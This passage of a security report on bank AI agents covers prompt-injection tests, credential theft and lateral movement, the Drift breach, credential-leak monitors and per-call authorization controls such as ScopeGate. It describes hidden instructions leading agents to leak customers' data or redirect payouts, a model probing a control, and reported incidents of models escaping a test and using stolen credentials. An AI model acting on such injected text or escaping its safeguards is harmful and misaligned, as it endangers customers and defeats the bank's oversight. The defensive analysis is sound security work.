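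In another test, TrendAI built an identity-checking system of the kind a bank might use, in which an agent extracted details from passport images and stored them in a database. An attacker uploaded a passport with hidden instructions. The agent copied other customers' passport details into the attacker's own record, and the system displayed them on the page where he was asked to confirm his information. The agent already had permission to read and write the whole database, so the attacker didn't need the database login. TrendAI tried 200 versions of the hidden instructions on 13 models, and most major vendors it tested had at least one model that leaked some or all of the data at least once.

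The example agent's broker would show the same weakness if an injection led the model to refund a valid charge. The request would go to the right processor, for an amount within the limit, and the broker would add the key. To stop the refund, the bank would have to check its own records and find that the customer had been charged only once.

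## Tracing movement into other bank systems and shutting it off

A credential broker and narrow tokens limit what a thief can take from an agent, but a bank should still plan for a credential to leak. The damage then depends on which systems accept that credential and what other credentials the thief finds in them. This lateral movement can reach other companies' systems, because many agents hold tokens for outside services.

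### A map of systems and credentials

The reviewer can draw the possible routes as a graph. Each point is a system, and an arrow runs from system u to system v if someone with access to u can find a credential there that v accepts. Everything an intruder could reach from a starting point s is then

Reach(s) = {v : a path of arrows leads from s to v}.

*SoK* (2025), a survey of trust and authorization in agents, cites earlier work that measures an action's impact in much the same way, as all the resources a party can access in a permission graph.

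Suppose the example agent's service account opens two systems, the customer records and a ticket database that holds customers' messages. Two years ago, an engineer pasted a token for the bank's payment service into a ticket while fixing a fault, and nobody revoked it. The payment service sends transfers to other banks. Its settings page, which the same token opens, shows a password for the settlement database, where the bank tracks what it owes those banks. The graph has four arrows:

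- service account → customer records
- service account → ticket database
- ticket database → payment service
- payment service → settlement database

The bank gave the service account access to two systems, but someone who steals its credential can reach four. The table shows the effect of one change.

| Change | Systems still within reach | Number |
|---|---|---|
| None | Customer records, ticket database, payment service, settlement database | 4 |
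| Block the account from customer records | Ticket database, payment service, settlement database | 3 |
| Delete the ticket, when a customer's file holds a second copy of the token | Customer records, ticket database, payment service, settlement database | 4 |
| Revoke the token | Customer records, ticket database | 2 |

Blocking access to the customer records would stop the agent from doing its job and still leave the payment service exposed. Deleting the ticket removes one route, but the copy in the customer's file provides another to the same place. Revoking the token removes every route that depends on it, and no working system needs the token.

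The result also depends on where the attacker starts. An attacker with the service account's credential can search every ticket for tokens, but one who can only plant text is limited to what the agent's tools return. If the message tool returns only the logged-in customer's tickets, the second attacker probably can't get the engineer's ticket. The reviewer should work through the graph from both starting points.

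The graph can overstate the danger, because a token may have expired or a thief may never find it among a million tickets. It can also understate the danger, because it omits routes that need no credential, such as software flaws. It goes out of date quickly, since a single credential pasted in the wrong place adds an arrow. A bank can scan its databases for text that looks like a key, but it also has to check default settings, which gave the agent in Unit 42's Vertex AI test a token with access to all the storage in a project.

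### Requests between agents

An intruder doesn't always need a credential to get from one agent to the next, because a compromised agent can simply ask another to act, as in AppOmni's test on ServiceNow. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models both routes. In its fleet of agents, each agent has an average of c technical links to others, such as a shared credential or tool, and a compromise crosses each link with probability q. Each agent can also exchange text with an average of c′ others, which accept a harmful request with probability p. On these assumptions, a compromised agent compromises about

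β = cq + c′p

others. In a large random network of this kind, a compromise can spread through a sizeable share of the fleet only if β is above 1. Suppose a bank's agents have four technical links each, with q = 0.2, and exchange text with three others, with p = 0.1. The technical links contribute 0.8 and the requests 0.3, for a total of 1.1. If the bank had examined only shared credentials, it would have expected an attack to die out.

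The model treats each link as independent, but agents built on the same language model might all accept the same false request, and an attack could then spread much further than the model's average. This work does not measure p or q for a real bank, so the model is more useful for showing that the two routes add up than for predicting an outbreak.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) proposes a limit on the damage when agents delegate to one another. The bank gives each resource a damage score from 0 to 1 and each agent a ceiling, and every action uses up part of the agent's budget. A compromised agent can then affect only

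resources in its scope ∩ resources with a score ≤ ceiling − budget already used.

If the example agent had a ceiling of 0.5 and had used 0.3, it could still read a ticket scored at 0.1 but not add a payee scored at 0.3. The paper proves that an agent further down the chain can never affect a resource that the agent above it cannot. The proof covers only authority that the bank delegated, so it doesn't apply to the engineer's forgotten token, which the payment service would accept without checking any agent's budget.

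### What slows an intruder in a bank

A stolen credential works only if the network lets the thief connect to the system that accepts it. If the payment service accepts connections only from the payment department's network, the token in the ticket is useless from the agent's machine and from the thief's own computer. Separation is harder when the agent needs to connect to the payment service, for example to issue refunds. The bank can then put a small program between them that forwards only refund requests.

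Many banks also require two people for a payment, one to enter it and one to release it, so a thief with one employee's login can enter a payment but can't release it. The rule fails if one service account has both roles, which can easily happen when a bank automates a process and gives the software both employees' permissions.

It may also fail if an agent makes the second check. PYMNTS's *Banks Adopting AI Agents After Seeing Benefits of AI Chatbots*, citing a Wall Street Journal report of June 2025, describes two kinds of agent at the bank BNY. One finds flaws in the bank's systems and writes fixes, which a human manager has to approve. The other validates payment instructions, but the article doesn't say whether a person also reviews those payments. If one agent prepares a payment and another validates it using the same altered invoice, both can make the same mistake.

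Fresh authentication means the payment service requires a new proof of identity when someone releases a payment, even if that person logged in a minute ago. A stolen session cookie or bearer token is therefore not enough to release a payment. The proof should apply to one amount and one recipient. Otherwise, an intruder who controls an employee's session could wait for her to authenticate and then release a different payment.

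These controls do little to protect data, because nobody has to approve each record that an agent reads. The bank can instead limit how fast the agent reads them. If the example agent's service account could read at most 500 records an hour, a thief would need 4,000 hours, or more than five months, to copy all 2,000,000 records. Demand on a busy day might exceed the limit and leave customers waiting, so the bank would have to set the limit using real traffic data. The argument for all these measures is based on how they work, not on trials with agents.

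### The Drift theft

In August 2025, an intruder used tokens belonging to Drift, a chat agent from the sales software firm Salesloft, to open many companies' customer databases. Companies put Drift on their websites and connect it to other software, including customer databases run by Salesforce. The connections used OAuth, a standard that lets one program act in another without knowing the user's password.

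According to an investigation by the security firm Mandiant, reported in Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June. The intruder downloaded code, added a guest user and set up automated workflows, then got into Drift's Amazon cloud environment and took the tokens for its customers' connections.

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's primary account, reports that the intruder used the tokens to export large amounts of data from Salesforce databases from 8 August until at least 18 August. The intruder then searched the data for passwords, Amazon access keys, and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Any that still worked would have let the intruder move from the customer database into another system. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it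 knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations.

The intruder took the tokens from the cloud environment behind the chat agent, and neither Google nor Salesloft describes prompt injection or any other manipulation of the agent. CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not explained how the intruder got into the GitHub account. A bank could have suffered this theft even if its agent had resisted every injection, because the supplier held the tokens.

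The case also offers some evidence for separating systems. Mandiant checked the separation between Drift and Salesloft's main application and found only limited reconnaissance in the main application. The separation may have held the intruder back, or the intruder may have had no reason to go further after obtaining the tokens.

### How close injection has come to core banking

A core banking system records a bank's accounts and balances. There appears to be no confirmed public case of prompt injection leading an attacker into one. Blue41 and Positive Security attacked real banks' assistants, but their tests stopped at the customer's app or session.

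Injection has gone further in other software. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) divides such attacks into seven stages, one of which is lateral movement to another user, app or device. The abstract reports that at least 21 attacks in the 36 studies and incidents examined passed through four or more stages, but the introduction gives the number as fifteen. Neither figure shows how often an injection leads to a second system, because an attack can pass through four stages without lateral movement and the list mixes researchers' demonstrations with real incidents.

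In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a cybersecurity test and used stolen credentials to move between systems in an intrusion at Hugging Face. Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026) reported in November that banks were reacting to this and similar incidents. A longer version in Hindustan Times, *US banks tighten AI agent controls after OpenAI and Hugging Face incidents*, cites Reuters' sources as saying that no bank had suffered such an incident so far. A German version, Reuters' *Insider*, makes the narrower claim that no large financial institution had been the target of a similar attack.

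The sources were anonymous and were discussing models that escape their safeguards, not prompt injection. A bank might also record an intrusion that began with a prompt-injected agent as ordinary credential theft, because its investigators would find the stolen credential in the logs. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore only weak evidence that none has occurred.

### Spotting an intruder's movements

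Security software can look for unusual logins. Researchers build a graph of which machines normally connect to which, then train a program to score how unusual each new connection is. *On Fair and Realistic Performance Evaluations for Graph-Based Lateral Movement Detectors* (Larroche, 2026), from France's national cybersecurity agency, re-tested Pikachu, Euler and Argus, three widely cited programs of this kind.

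One of his datasets came from a real network of about 16,000 machines at Los Alamos National Laboratory. After he prepared it, the test portion contained 369,569,626 events, of which 702 were malicious. A program that wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the harmless events would raise about 370,000 false alarms.

Larroche therefore reported average precision, which is the share of alarms that are real, averaged over alarm thresholds that catch more or fewer of the attacks. Argus did best, with 0.09%, or about one real alarm in 1,100. Its developers had reported 32.27%. On a second dataset, from a simulated company, all three programs did about as well as guessing at detecting lateral movement alone.

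Earlier tests were easier. Some researchers removed harmless users from the data, which a bank can't do because it doesn't know in advance which users are harmless. Others counted all traffic from a compromised machine as an attack. Larroche concludes that detecting lateral movement "remains an open problem", though he notes that an analyst who catches one step of an intrusion can often uncover the rest.

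An agent's account may be easier to watch than an employee's, because the agent should connect to only a few systems. The bank can list the permitted connections and raise an alarm at any other, without training a detection program. After the Drift theft, Salesloft told its partners to apply a similar rule. Drift's real traffic came from a known set of internet addresses, so any successful use of a Drift token from another address was suspect. The rule would have been more useful before the theft. It also misses an intruder who works from inside the agent's own environment, where the address and connections look normal.

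### Decoys, leak counts and probes

A bank can also watch for the theft itself. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (Chauhan and Revankar, 2026) presents a prototype with three monitors for an agent whose context contains credentials.

The first monitor uses decoy credentials, often called honeytokens. These have no legitimate use, so any appearance of one in the agent's output suggests an attack. The prototype generates decoys with the same character patterns as real credentials and adds them to the model's context. If the context holds m real credentials and k decoys, and an attacker picks one at random, the chance of catching him is

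k/(m + k) × (1 − β),

where β here is the share of leaked decoys that the detector misses. With one real credential, four decoys and a miss rate of 1%, the chance is 79%. If a broker keeps every real credential out of the context, m is zero and the chance rises to 99%, with nothing of value for the attacker to take. The formula fails if the attacker can tell which credential is real, for example because a label connects it to a working tool.

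Decoys can also help outside the agent. The example agent's bank could put a fake payment token in the ticket database and have the payment service raise an alarm whenever someone tries to use it. The Drift intruder searched stolen data for Amazon keys, so a decoy key in that data might have revealed the theft, but only if the intruder had tried to use it.

The second monitor adds up small leaks. An attacker can ask for a few characters of a password per message, so no single reply looks suspicious. The prototype estimates how many bits of the secret each reply reveals and keeps a running total. It starts removing suspicious text when the total reaches 90% of its limit and blocks the reply at 100%.

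Chauhan and Revankar tested this on 50 invented conversations of 20 turns, each with four to eight leak attempts. With a budget of 10 bits, the monitor detected 90% of the attacks, at turn 9 on average, and blocked nothing by mistake. Llama Guard, a safety filter that examined each turn separately, detected 12%. In the attacks the monitor missed, the leak attempts came early and ended before the total reached 10 bits.

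The estimate for one turn can't exceed about 4.09 bits, so the total needs at least three turns to reach 10 bits. An attacker who gets the whole secret in one reply stays under the budget, so the other monitors have to catch the attack. An attacker can also reset the total by starting a new session, unless the bank keeps a total for each customer.

The third monitor is a probe of the model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes as it processes text. The prototype reads the last quarter of the layers just before the model starts its reply. At that point, the activations can reflect both the credentials and the attacker's request. For each layer, it measures how far the activations z are from their average μ on 500 harmless prompts:

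distance = √ Σᵢ (zᵢ − μᵢ)² / (σᵢ² + 0.001),

where σᵢ² is the normal variation of the i-th number. A small neural network then turns the distances into a warning. Because the probe works before the model writes anything, an attacker can't evade it just by asking for the password in code.

On a model with 7 billion parameters, the probe ranked a credential-seeking prompt above a harmless one 99.8% of the time, compared with 90% for the best detector that read the output. Chauhan and Revankar knew where the credentials were, and they warn that results might be worse in a working system. A bank could use the earlier test with four versions of a document to help check whether the probe reacts to theft or only to how the attacks are written.

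They also ran the monitors together on single-turn attacks from public benchmarks:

| Setup | Attacks detected | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Input filter | 60% | 15% |
| Text detector for decoys alone | 30% | 0% |
| Prototype without the probe | 71% | 0.8% |
| Probe alone | 88% | 1.5% |
| Full prototype | 94% | 1.8% |

If the example agent handled 100,000 harmless prompts a day, the full prototype would flag about 1,800 of them. A bank could have software pause those sessions, but it would need staff to release them. The probe also requires access to the model's internal numbers, which a bank that rents a model from another company usually doesn't have.

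The most serious gap for a financial agent is that the prototype doesn't check the values in tool calls. An attacker could get the agent to put a password in the reference field of a one-cent transfer, and none of the monitors would examine it. Chauhan and Revankar recommend applying the decoy check and the running total to tool calls before the software runs them.

### Records the agent can't alter

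After an alarm, investigators need to know which systems the agent used, what it did there and whether a person approved it. An intruder has good reason to delete that evidence. In the Drift theft, the intruder deleted the records of searches run in Salesforce (query jobs). Larsen and colleagues found the logs unaffected, so victims could still check what the intruder had taken.

A bank can protect the agent's log from tampering by sending each entry to a separate system where the agent's account can add entries but not change or delete them. The software that runs the tools should write the entries, because a misled model might describe its actions wrongly. Entries should identify each credential by a reference number, because anyone who read a log full of working tokens could use them to reach more systems.

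The agent's own log is incomplete once someone has stolen the agent's credential. If a thief copies the payment token from the ticket database and uses it from his own computer, only the payment service records the transfer. The bank therefore needs logs from every system the agent can reach, and those systems' clocks must agree closely enough to put events in order. The bank may not have an outside supplier's logs, so its contract should require the supplier to provide them.

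### Stopping the agent and restoring service

*SENTINEL-RL* (2026), a paper on automating security work, argues that defenders can hardly decide which machine to isolate without studying which accounts connect to which systems. The reachability graph gives the bank that information before an incident. For the example agent, the response would follow this order:

1. Stop the agent. The bank ends its sessions, blocks new ones and holds any payments it has queued. A running agent could otherwise obtain fresh tokens or start other programs that continue after it stops. The bank should keep a copy of the machine, because wiping it would destroy evidence.
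2. Revoke the tokens. Stopping the agent has no effect on copies a thief already has. The bank revokes the service account's credential and every credential that someone could have found by following the arrows, including the payment token in the ticket.
3. Replace the secrets. The bank first closes the route that the intruder used, because the intruder could steal new passwords in the same way. It also looks for accounts the intruder created.
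4. Restore the service. The bank reconnects one system at a time, starting with read-only access, and watches each for a while before adding the next.

If a thief is using a stolen token elsewhere, revoking it is more urgent than stopping the agent. On 20 August 2025, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active Salesforce tokens, 12 days after the first known theft. Short-lived tokens help because some may expire before anyone notices the theft.

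Drift itself stayed online for another 16 days. By 28 August, Google had found that the intruder had also stolen tokens for Drift's email connection and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of accounts. Revoking only the tokens known to be stolen had been too narrow, and Google then advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

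Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September, replaced credentials and tightened its settings. It brought the chat service back on 16 September and restored its connections to other companies' software in stages. Salesloft could cancel the OAuth tokens centrally, but customers who had connected Drift with their own API keys had to revoke those keys themselves. A bank should therefore keep a list of these keys and know who can revoke each one at night.

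Revoking tokens may not remove an intruder who has another way in. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, the Drift intruder kept a separate identity that would have let them return after the tokens stopped working. Larsen and colleagues also advised victims to search their own Salesforce data for passwords and keys and replace any they found, because the intruder had been looking for these.

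If the example agent handles most refunds, stopping it will make customers wait while employees process refunds by hand, which some may have forgotten how to do. Managers who expect these delays are likely to hesitate to stop the agent. A bank can make the decision easier by having separate switches for different functions, so that it can turn off payee changes and refunds while customers can still ask about their transactions.

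### What US banks are doing

Reuters reported that several large and mid-sized US banks had set up teams to study the July incidents and were tightening controls on their own agents. Its report attributes the measures to between one and four sources each:

| Measure | Sources |
|---|---|
| Limit what internal agents can access, for example by separating them from critical systems | 4 |
| Review kill switches, and study how to detect an agent using an employee's credentials | 4 |
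| Restrict agents' credentials and keep test systems away from daily operations | 2 |
| Bring agents into the bank's existing system for managing identities and access | 2 |
| Limit how long agents can work, and keep passwords and records beyond their reach | 1 |
| Test backup processes for work such as loan processing and fraud detection | 1 |

A kill switch here disconnects an agent from other systems and identifies any processes it has created. The measures match the needs described above fairly closely, but the article doesn't say which banks have adopted which ones or how well they work. Some are older than the July incidents. Three sources said banks had tested, reinforced or extended existing access controls, and the German version says many had restricted their agents before the incidents.

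A survey suggests that not all banks are ready to shut an agent down. Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance software, asked 230 US banking professionals in the first half of 2026 where their bank was least prepared for AI risks. According to American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*, 34% chose kill switches and 38% chose reporting AI failures to regulators. The headline's 72% is the sum of these figures and overstates the result, because a bank can have a kill switch and still consider it its weakest area. The survey included small community banks and took place before the July incidents.

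The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Reserve, which supervise US banks, were asking about kill switches in routine examinations by June 2026, according to The Financial Express. In another version of the same report, The Daily Record (2026) adds that examiners wanted to know who had the authority to intervene and whether tools could reach data they were not authorized to access. They also asked whether suppliers and their subcontractors met the bank's own security standards, a question Drift's customers would have had reason to ask.

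The example agent's bank could test the switch, since a written answer to an examiner doesn't establish that it works. The bank could turn the agent off on an ordinary weekday, try the agent's old token against every system on the graph, and time how long employees take to issue the first refund by hand.

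## Checking each action outside the model

A kill switch helps only after someone has noticed an attack. To prevent a harmful payment, the bank has to check each tool call before it runs, using software that the model can't influence. This check doesn't depend on how the attacker misled the model, or on whether the agent ever held a key.

### Having a tool and being allowed to use it

Giving an agent a tool and allowing a particular call to it are separate decisions. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) calls the choice of tools capability gating. A developer makes that choice once, when setting up the agent. Per-call authorization happens each time the model proposes an action, and the decision depends on the values in the call, the user and the session.

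The example agent has a refund tool, so capability gating allows both a €45 refund for a duplicate charge and a €4,500 refund to an attacker's accomplice. Agent software often checks that each value has the right form, for example that an amount is a number, but an attacker's account number has the right form too. If the software checks nothing else, the bank in effect permits any correctly formed request from the model, including one prompted by text that a stranger wrote.

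### The framework audit

In June 2026, Mellafe Zuvic, an independent researcher in Chile, examined the public source code of LangChain (with its companion LangGraph) and LlamaIndex, two frameworks for building agents, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. He looked for per-call authorization, in which fixed rules check the values in each call the model proposes and block the call if the check fails. None of the three products provided it, though all provided capability gating by default.

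LangChain looks up the tool the model named, usually checks the form of the values the model supplied, and runs the tool. LlamaIndex confirms that the named tool exists and passes it the model's values. Stripe's toolkit lets a developer restrict which actions an agent may take and what its API key permits. Within those limits, the toolkit forwards whatever amount, customer or payment the model specifies.

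Mellafe Zuvic wrote a model output that proposed changing a merchant's payout account to an attacker's, and gave it to LangChain. LangChain ran the call, which changed the account in a simulated payment system. He reproduced the gap in LlamaIndex. Because he wrote the model output himself, the demonstration doesn't measure how often a model would make such a call.

He doesn't call the gap a software vulnerability, since all three products leave the check to the developer by design. That is fair, but a developer who relies on the defaults still ends up with a confused deputy.

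### Whether the defaults have changed

LangChain's *Human in the loop* describes an optional component that pauses a tool call until a person approves, edits or rejects it. A developer can make the pause depend on the values in the call, for example by pausing only refunds above €200. But the default is still the one in the audit, because a tool runs without review unless the developer adds the component and lists that tool.

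LangChain runs the value test again when the agent resumes, and if the call no longer needs approval, the tool runs even if the reviewer rejected the call. For example, suppose a developer requires approval once the day's refunds pass a certain total. If a supervisor rejects a refund at 23:58 and the agent resumes at 00:01, the total has reset to zero and the refund goes through. LangChain warns developers that the test must always give the same result for the same call.

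LlamaIndex's *Human in the loop* directs developers to write any confirmation step into each tool, the same arrangement the audit found. The guide is undated, so it doesn't establish whether the default has changed since the audit. Its sample tool displays "Are you sure you want to proceed?" without a payee or amount.

Stripe provides more by default. If a company tags an API key as belonging to an agent, that key needs a person's approval for refunds, payouts, outbound payments and transfers, currency conversions and subscription cancellations, according to Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals*. Stripe enforces these rules on its own servers, so they apply whichever framework the agent uses. The audit covered only the public toolkit, so the rules may already have existed in June.

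Stripe's documentation is inconsistent about whether its default rules cover the action in Mellafe Zuvic's demonstration. According to Stripe's *API keys*, the default rules cover changes to an account's configuration, but the detailed list does not include adding or changing a bank account. Once an attacker changes the payout account, the next routine payout will go to him without further approval. A company can create its own rule for such changes, and should check that it has one.

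Stripe's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* says that from December 2026 the company's hosted server for agents will stop accepting ordinary API keys. Customers will have to use an agent-tagged key, which has approval rules, or log in as a user. Choosing which tools an agent can use is not enough. On this server, for example, a single tool can create a refund, update a customer's details or cancel a subscription, so a developer who allows it for one purpose allows it for all of them.

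A bank can also buy the missing check. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a gateway that compares each tool call with the customer's rules before passing it on. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), published in March, before the audit, the rules sit outside the agent's code and the gateway refuses any request that no rule permits. The bank still has to set up the gateway, write the rules and send every call through it.

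### ScopeGate step by step

Mellafe Zuvic published a control of his own, ScopeGate, which sits between the model and the tools. It receives the tool's name, the proposed values and some information that the model can't write, and either allows the call or refuses it. No language model takes part in the decision. ScopeGate works through five steps:

1. Permitted tool: it refuses any tool that the policy doesn't list, including one the agent discovered while working.
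2. Permitted values: for each value that the policy restricts, such as an account number, it looks for the proposed value on a list of allowed ones.
3. Money ceiling: for a payment or refund, the amount must be an ordinary number between zero and the ceiling.
4. Protection against repeats: where the policy requires it, the call must come with an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the receiving service recognize a request it has already handled. Trusted software supplies the key.
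5. Denial by default: a call runs only if it passes every earlier step, and any error counts as a refusal.

Suppose an email leads a merchant's agent to propose a new payout account. The policy lists the tool, so the call passes the first step. The list of permitted accounts contains only the merchant's own, so the call fails the second step and the tool never runs. Mellafe Zuvic got this result when sending ScopeGate the same call that LangChain had carried out.

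The table adds two refunds, with a ceiling of €200.

| Step | New payout account | Refund of €45 | Refund of €900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted tool | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Permitted values | Refused | Pass | Pass |
| Money ceiling | Not reached | Pass | Refused |
| Protection against repeats | Not reached | Pass | Not reached |
| Result | Refused | Allowed | Refused |

A policy author can leave gaps that the last step doesn't close. ScopeGate restricts only the values that the policy mentions, so a rule that limits a payment's amount but omits its destination would let the money go anywhere. *ToolFence* (2026), a similar design, rejects a call unless the policy covers every value in it. This is safer, but adding a harmless field to a tool would break the agent until someone updated the policy.

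The protection against repeats is also narrower than its name suggests. ScopeGate only checks that a key is present, so the payment service has to recognize a reused key. If trusted software issues a new key for each call, a hijacked agent can still request 50 separate refunds.

A bank can run ScopeGate inside the agent's program, beside it, or in a central gateway, although Mellafe Zuvic tested only the first. In all three, every call that changes something has to pass through the check. An agent that can run code and has access to a payment key could bypass the check by contacting the payment service directly, so the bank also needs the broker or the network limits described earlier.

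### Why the policy can't come from the model

An injection can change the account number that the model proposes, but not the list that ScopeGate compares it with. This protection disappears if a model writes the list, because the same injection could corrupt the list too. Mellafe Zuvic therefore excludes model output from every part of the policy, including parts prepared in advance or loaded at the start of a session, and keeps the policy fixed during a conversation.

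The rule also has to cover indirect routes. A merchant may have only one payout account, but the example agent's bank can't type out the permitted payees of 2,000,000 customers, so its software would load each customer's list from the bank's records at login. If a hijacked agent added a stranger as a payee on Monday, the stranger would be on the list on Tuesday, and a payment to him would pass. To prevent this, the list should contain only payees that the customer confirmed on a screen the model doesn't control.

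Keeping the policy fixed is inconvenient for a customer who wants to add her landlord to the list and pay the rent in one conversation. The bank could make an exception and let the confirmation screen update the list immediately, since the model can't influence that screen.

Some products don't follow the rule strictly. AWS lets staff describe a policy in ordinary language and automatically converts the description into formal rules. A language model probably does the conversion, which would make part of the policy model output. An attacker's text is unlikely to be present at that stage, so the main danger is a mistake in the conversion, and an employee can read the finished rule before switching it on.

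*MetaPermit* (2026) departs further from the rule by using a language model while the agent is working. The model fills in attributes from fixed lists, such as whether a payee fits the user's request, and ordinary software applies a policy to those attributes to allow or refuse the call. In the paper's example, Alice's agent tries to send money to Eve. The software blocks the call because Eve doesn't fit Alice's request, and tells the agent why. The agent can then pay Bob, the payee Alice wanted.

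*MetaPermit* argues that an injection would have to produce a combination of attributes that satisfies the policy, which is harder than getting a model to answer "allow". This is plausible, but the model reads the results of earlier tool calls, which can contain the attacker's text. A bank could use such a model as an extra reason to refuse a call, but never as a reason to allow one that the fixed rules would block.

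### What the tests found

In the first of three main tests, Mellafe Zuvic sent ScopeGate 48 unauthorized calls designed to slip through, with altered account numbers, misspelled tool names, strange amounts and missing idempotency keys. ScopeGate allowed none of them. These calls had exposed a bug in an earlier version, which refused an amount only if it was greater than the ceiling. A call passed if its amount was the special value "not a number", because any such comparison with that value is false. ScopeGate now allows an amount only if the check confirms that it is within the range.

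Next, a language model, GLM-5.2, tried to get past ScopeGate 40 times, receiving the reason for each refusal. It produced 29 unauthorized calls, and ScopeGate refused all of them. Of the other 11 attempts, nine were malformed and two were harmless calls that ScopeGate correctly allowed.

ScopeGate allowed all ten legitimate calls that two agents made in a simulated payment service. When the agents read a message that presented a switch to the attacker's account as a routine finance update, each tried to change the payout account in all ten trials, and ScopeGate stopped every attempt.

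These are good results for a small piece of software, but the same person wrote the control, the policy and the tests, and all the payments were simulated. The ten legitimate calls are too few to estimate how often ScopeGate would wrongly refuse a bank's customers. If it wrongly refused 26% of legitimate calls, it would still allow all ten about one time in 20.

The refusals are also unsurprising, since the program only has to compare an account number with a list that contains one account. The tests show that the code does this reliably, even with odd input, but not whether a bank can write and maintain a correct policy for thousands of kinds of transaction, which is probably harder. Surapani and colleagues, whose review covers research up to mid-2026, still count enforcement while the agent is running among the main unsolved problems.

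### A ceiling on losses

ScopeGate's money ceiling applies to one call at a time, so the bank also needs to count calls. If m is the largest refund and n is the number allowed per day, refunds can cost the bank at most

L = n × m

a day. With refunds capped at €200 each and 50 a day, L is €10,000. The limit holds even if an attacker controls everything the model writes, because ordinary software does the counting. A similar cap on each wallet would have reduced the loss in the Bankr theft.

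A limit of 50 refunds per customer would allow €10,000 for each of 2,000,000 customers, so the bank has to count refunds across the whole agent. It also has to keep the count at a point every refund passes through. If the agent's own program keeps the count, a thief can avoid the limit by using a stolen processor key on another computer. In the earlier example, that key could have cost the bank €17,280,000 in a day, but only €10,000 if the processor had enforced the limit.

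If the count resets at midnight, an attacker can issue 50 refunds just before and 50 just after, for €20,000 within minutes. Counting over the previous 24 hours prevents this. The software also has to reserve a place in the count before each refund runs, or two calls made at the same moment could both take the last place. *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing agents' permissions, keeps a call in the count even if the tool fails, so an attacker can't gain extra attempts from failures. However, failed calls during an outage at the processor could use up the day's allowance.

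A low limit also blocks genuine refunds. If one customer in 10,000 needed a refund on a given day, the bank would receive 200 requests and the agent could handle only 50. Raising the limit to 200 refunds a day would raise the possible loss to €40,000. If most refunds are small, the bank could instead allow 200 a day of up to €50 each and keep the possible loss at €10,000. Under any of these limits, an attacker could deliberately use up the allowance, and employees would have to process the genuine refunds.

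An attacker could still take €9,900 a day without exceeding the limit until someone noticed, or €49,500 over five days. ScopeGate can use its lists to check that a charge exists and that its refund is small enough, but not that the customer asked for the refund or that the shop charged her twice. To confirm the double charge, the refund tool has to look for the duplicate in the bank's records.

A cap on amounts does not prevent harm from actions that move no money. For example, an attacker can take over an account by changing its contact email, or use the agent to read a customer's transactions. ScopeGate also does not check text that the agent sends to the customer, so it would not have stopped the false login request in Blue41's test. A hijacked agent could also tell the customer that a refund was on its way when the software had refused it. The app can reduce this risk by showing the status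 of refunds directly from the bank's records.

### Acting with the customer's authority

The bank has less to check if it gives the agent the session token described earlier instead of the service account's broad authority. The token works only for the logged-in customer, so the agent can't reach anything the customer isn't allowed to reach, which means it can't be a confused deputy as Siu and colleagues define the term.

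A rule can check both the token and the values in the call. A sample in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* allows a refund only if the token belongs to a user called John and the amount is under $500. Another AWS example is almost the same, but names the user "refund-agent". If every session used that name, the rule would still limit the amount, but it couldn't distinguish one customer from another.

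Refunds don't fit this arrangement neatly, because the customer isn't allowed to post them herself. Her token can prove who is asking, but the refund service still has to check whether the bank owes her the money. The token also doesn't stop a stranger from using instructions in a payment reference to get himself added as a payee.

Work without a customer present is harder still. Stripe ends an agent's session 14 days after the user logged in, even if the agent stays active, so a monthly job would need a new login each time. For agents that work independently, Stripe recommends an agent key, which identifies the agent but not the person it is acting for. A platform that acts for many merchants through Stripe's server also has to use its own key. The bank or platform must then check each call to stop one customer's request from reaching another's account.

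### Confirmation that shows the payee and amount

A person asked to approve a payment can catch a wrong payee that every rule allows, provided the screen shows the account number and amount that the software will actually use. If the model writes the approval request, a hijacked model can describe a payment to a thief as the monthly rent.

When an agent acts for a user on Stripe's server, the user has to approve refunds and outgoing payments on Stripe's site. The agent supplies the link to the approval request, so a hijacked agent could send the user to an imitation page that steals her login. A bank can avoid this by sending the request straight to its app.

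Adding a new recipient on that server isn't marked as needing the same confirmation. An attacker could therefore get the agent to save his account under a familiar supplier's name, then wait for a genuine invoice. When the user approved the payment, she would see a name she recognized. The approval screen should show the account number and mark the account as new.

An approval should also apply to only one call. *Agenra* ties each approval to the exact tool and values, and lets the software use it once. If the model changes the amount after the customer has approved it, she has to approve the new amount. She also has to approve again if a payment fails. This is annoying when the cause is a bad connection, but it prevents one approval from producing two payments.

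Checking 200 refunds a day at 30 seconds each would take an employee 100 minutes, and people who approve almost everything may stop reading the requests. The bank can require confirmation only for unusual calls. Stripe, for instance, lets a company require approval above a certain amount or after a certain number of requests. If the bank required approval only above €50, an attacker could stay below that, but 50 such refunds a day would cost at most €2,500.

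### Keeping outside text from choosing actions

An agent can also keep outside text away from the model that plans its work. CaMeL, a 2025 design by researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, uses two models. The first receives the user's request but not the outside text, and writes the steps as a short program. The second reads the outside text but has no tools, and can only return values to the program. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks them against a policy before each tool call.

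For the customer a shop charged twice, the program would read her transactions, look for a duplicate and request a refund. A stranger's payment reference couldn't add a step to create a payee, because the program exists before the software reads the reference. The stranger might still influence a value, for example by making the second model pick the wrong charge, so the values need checking too.

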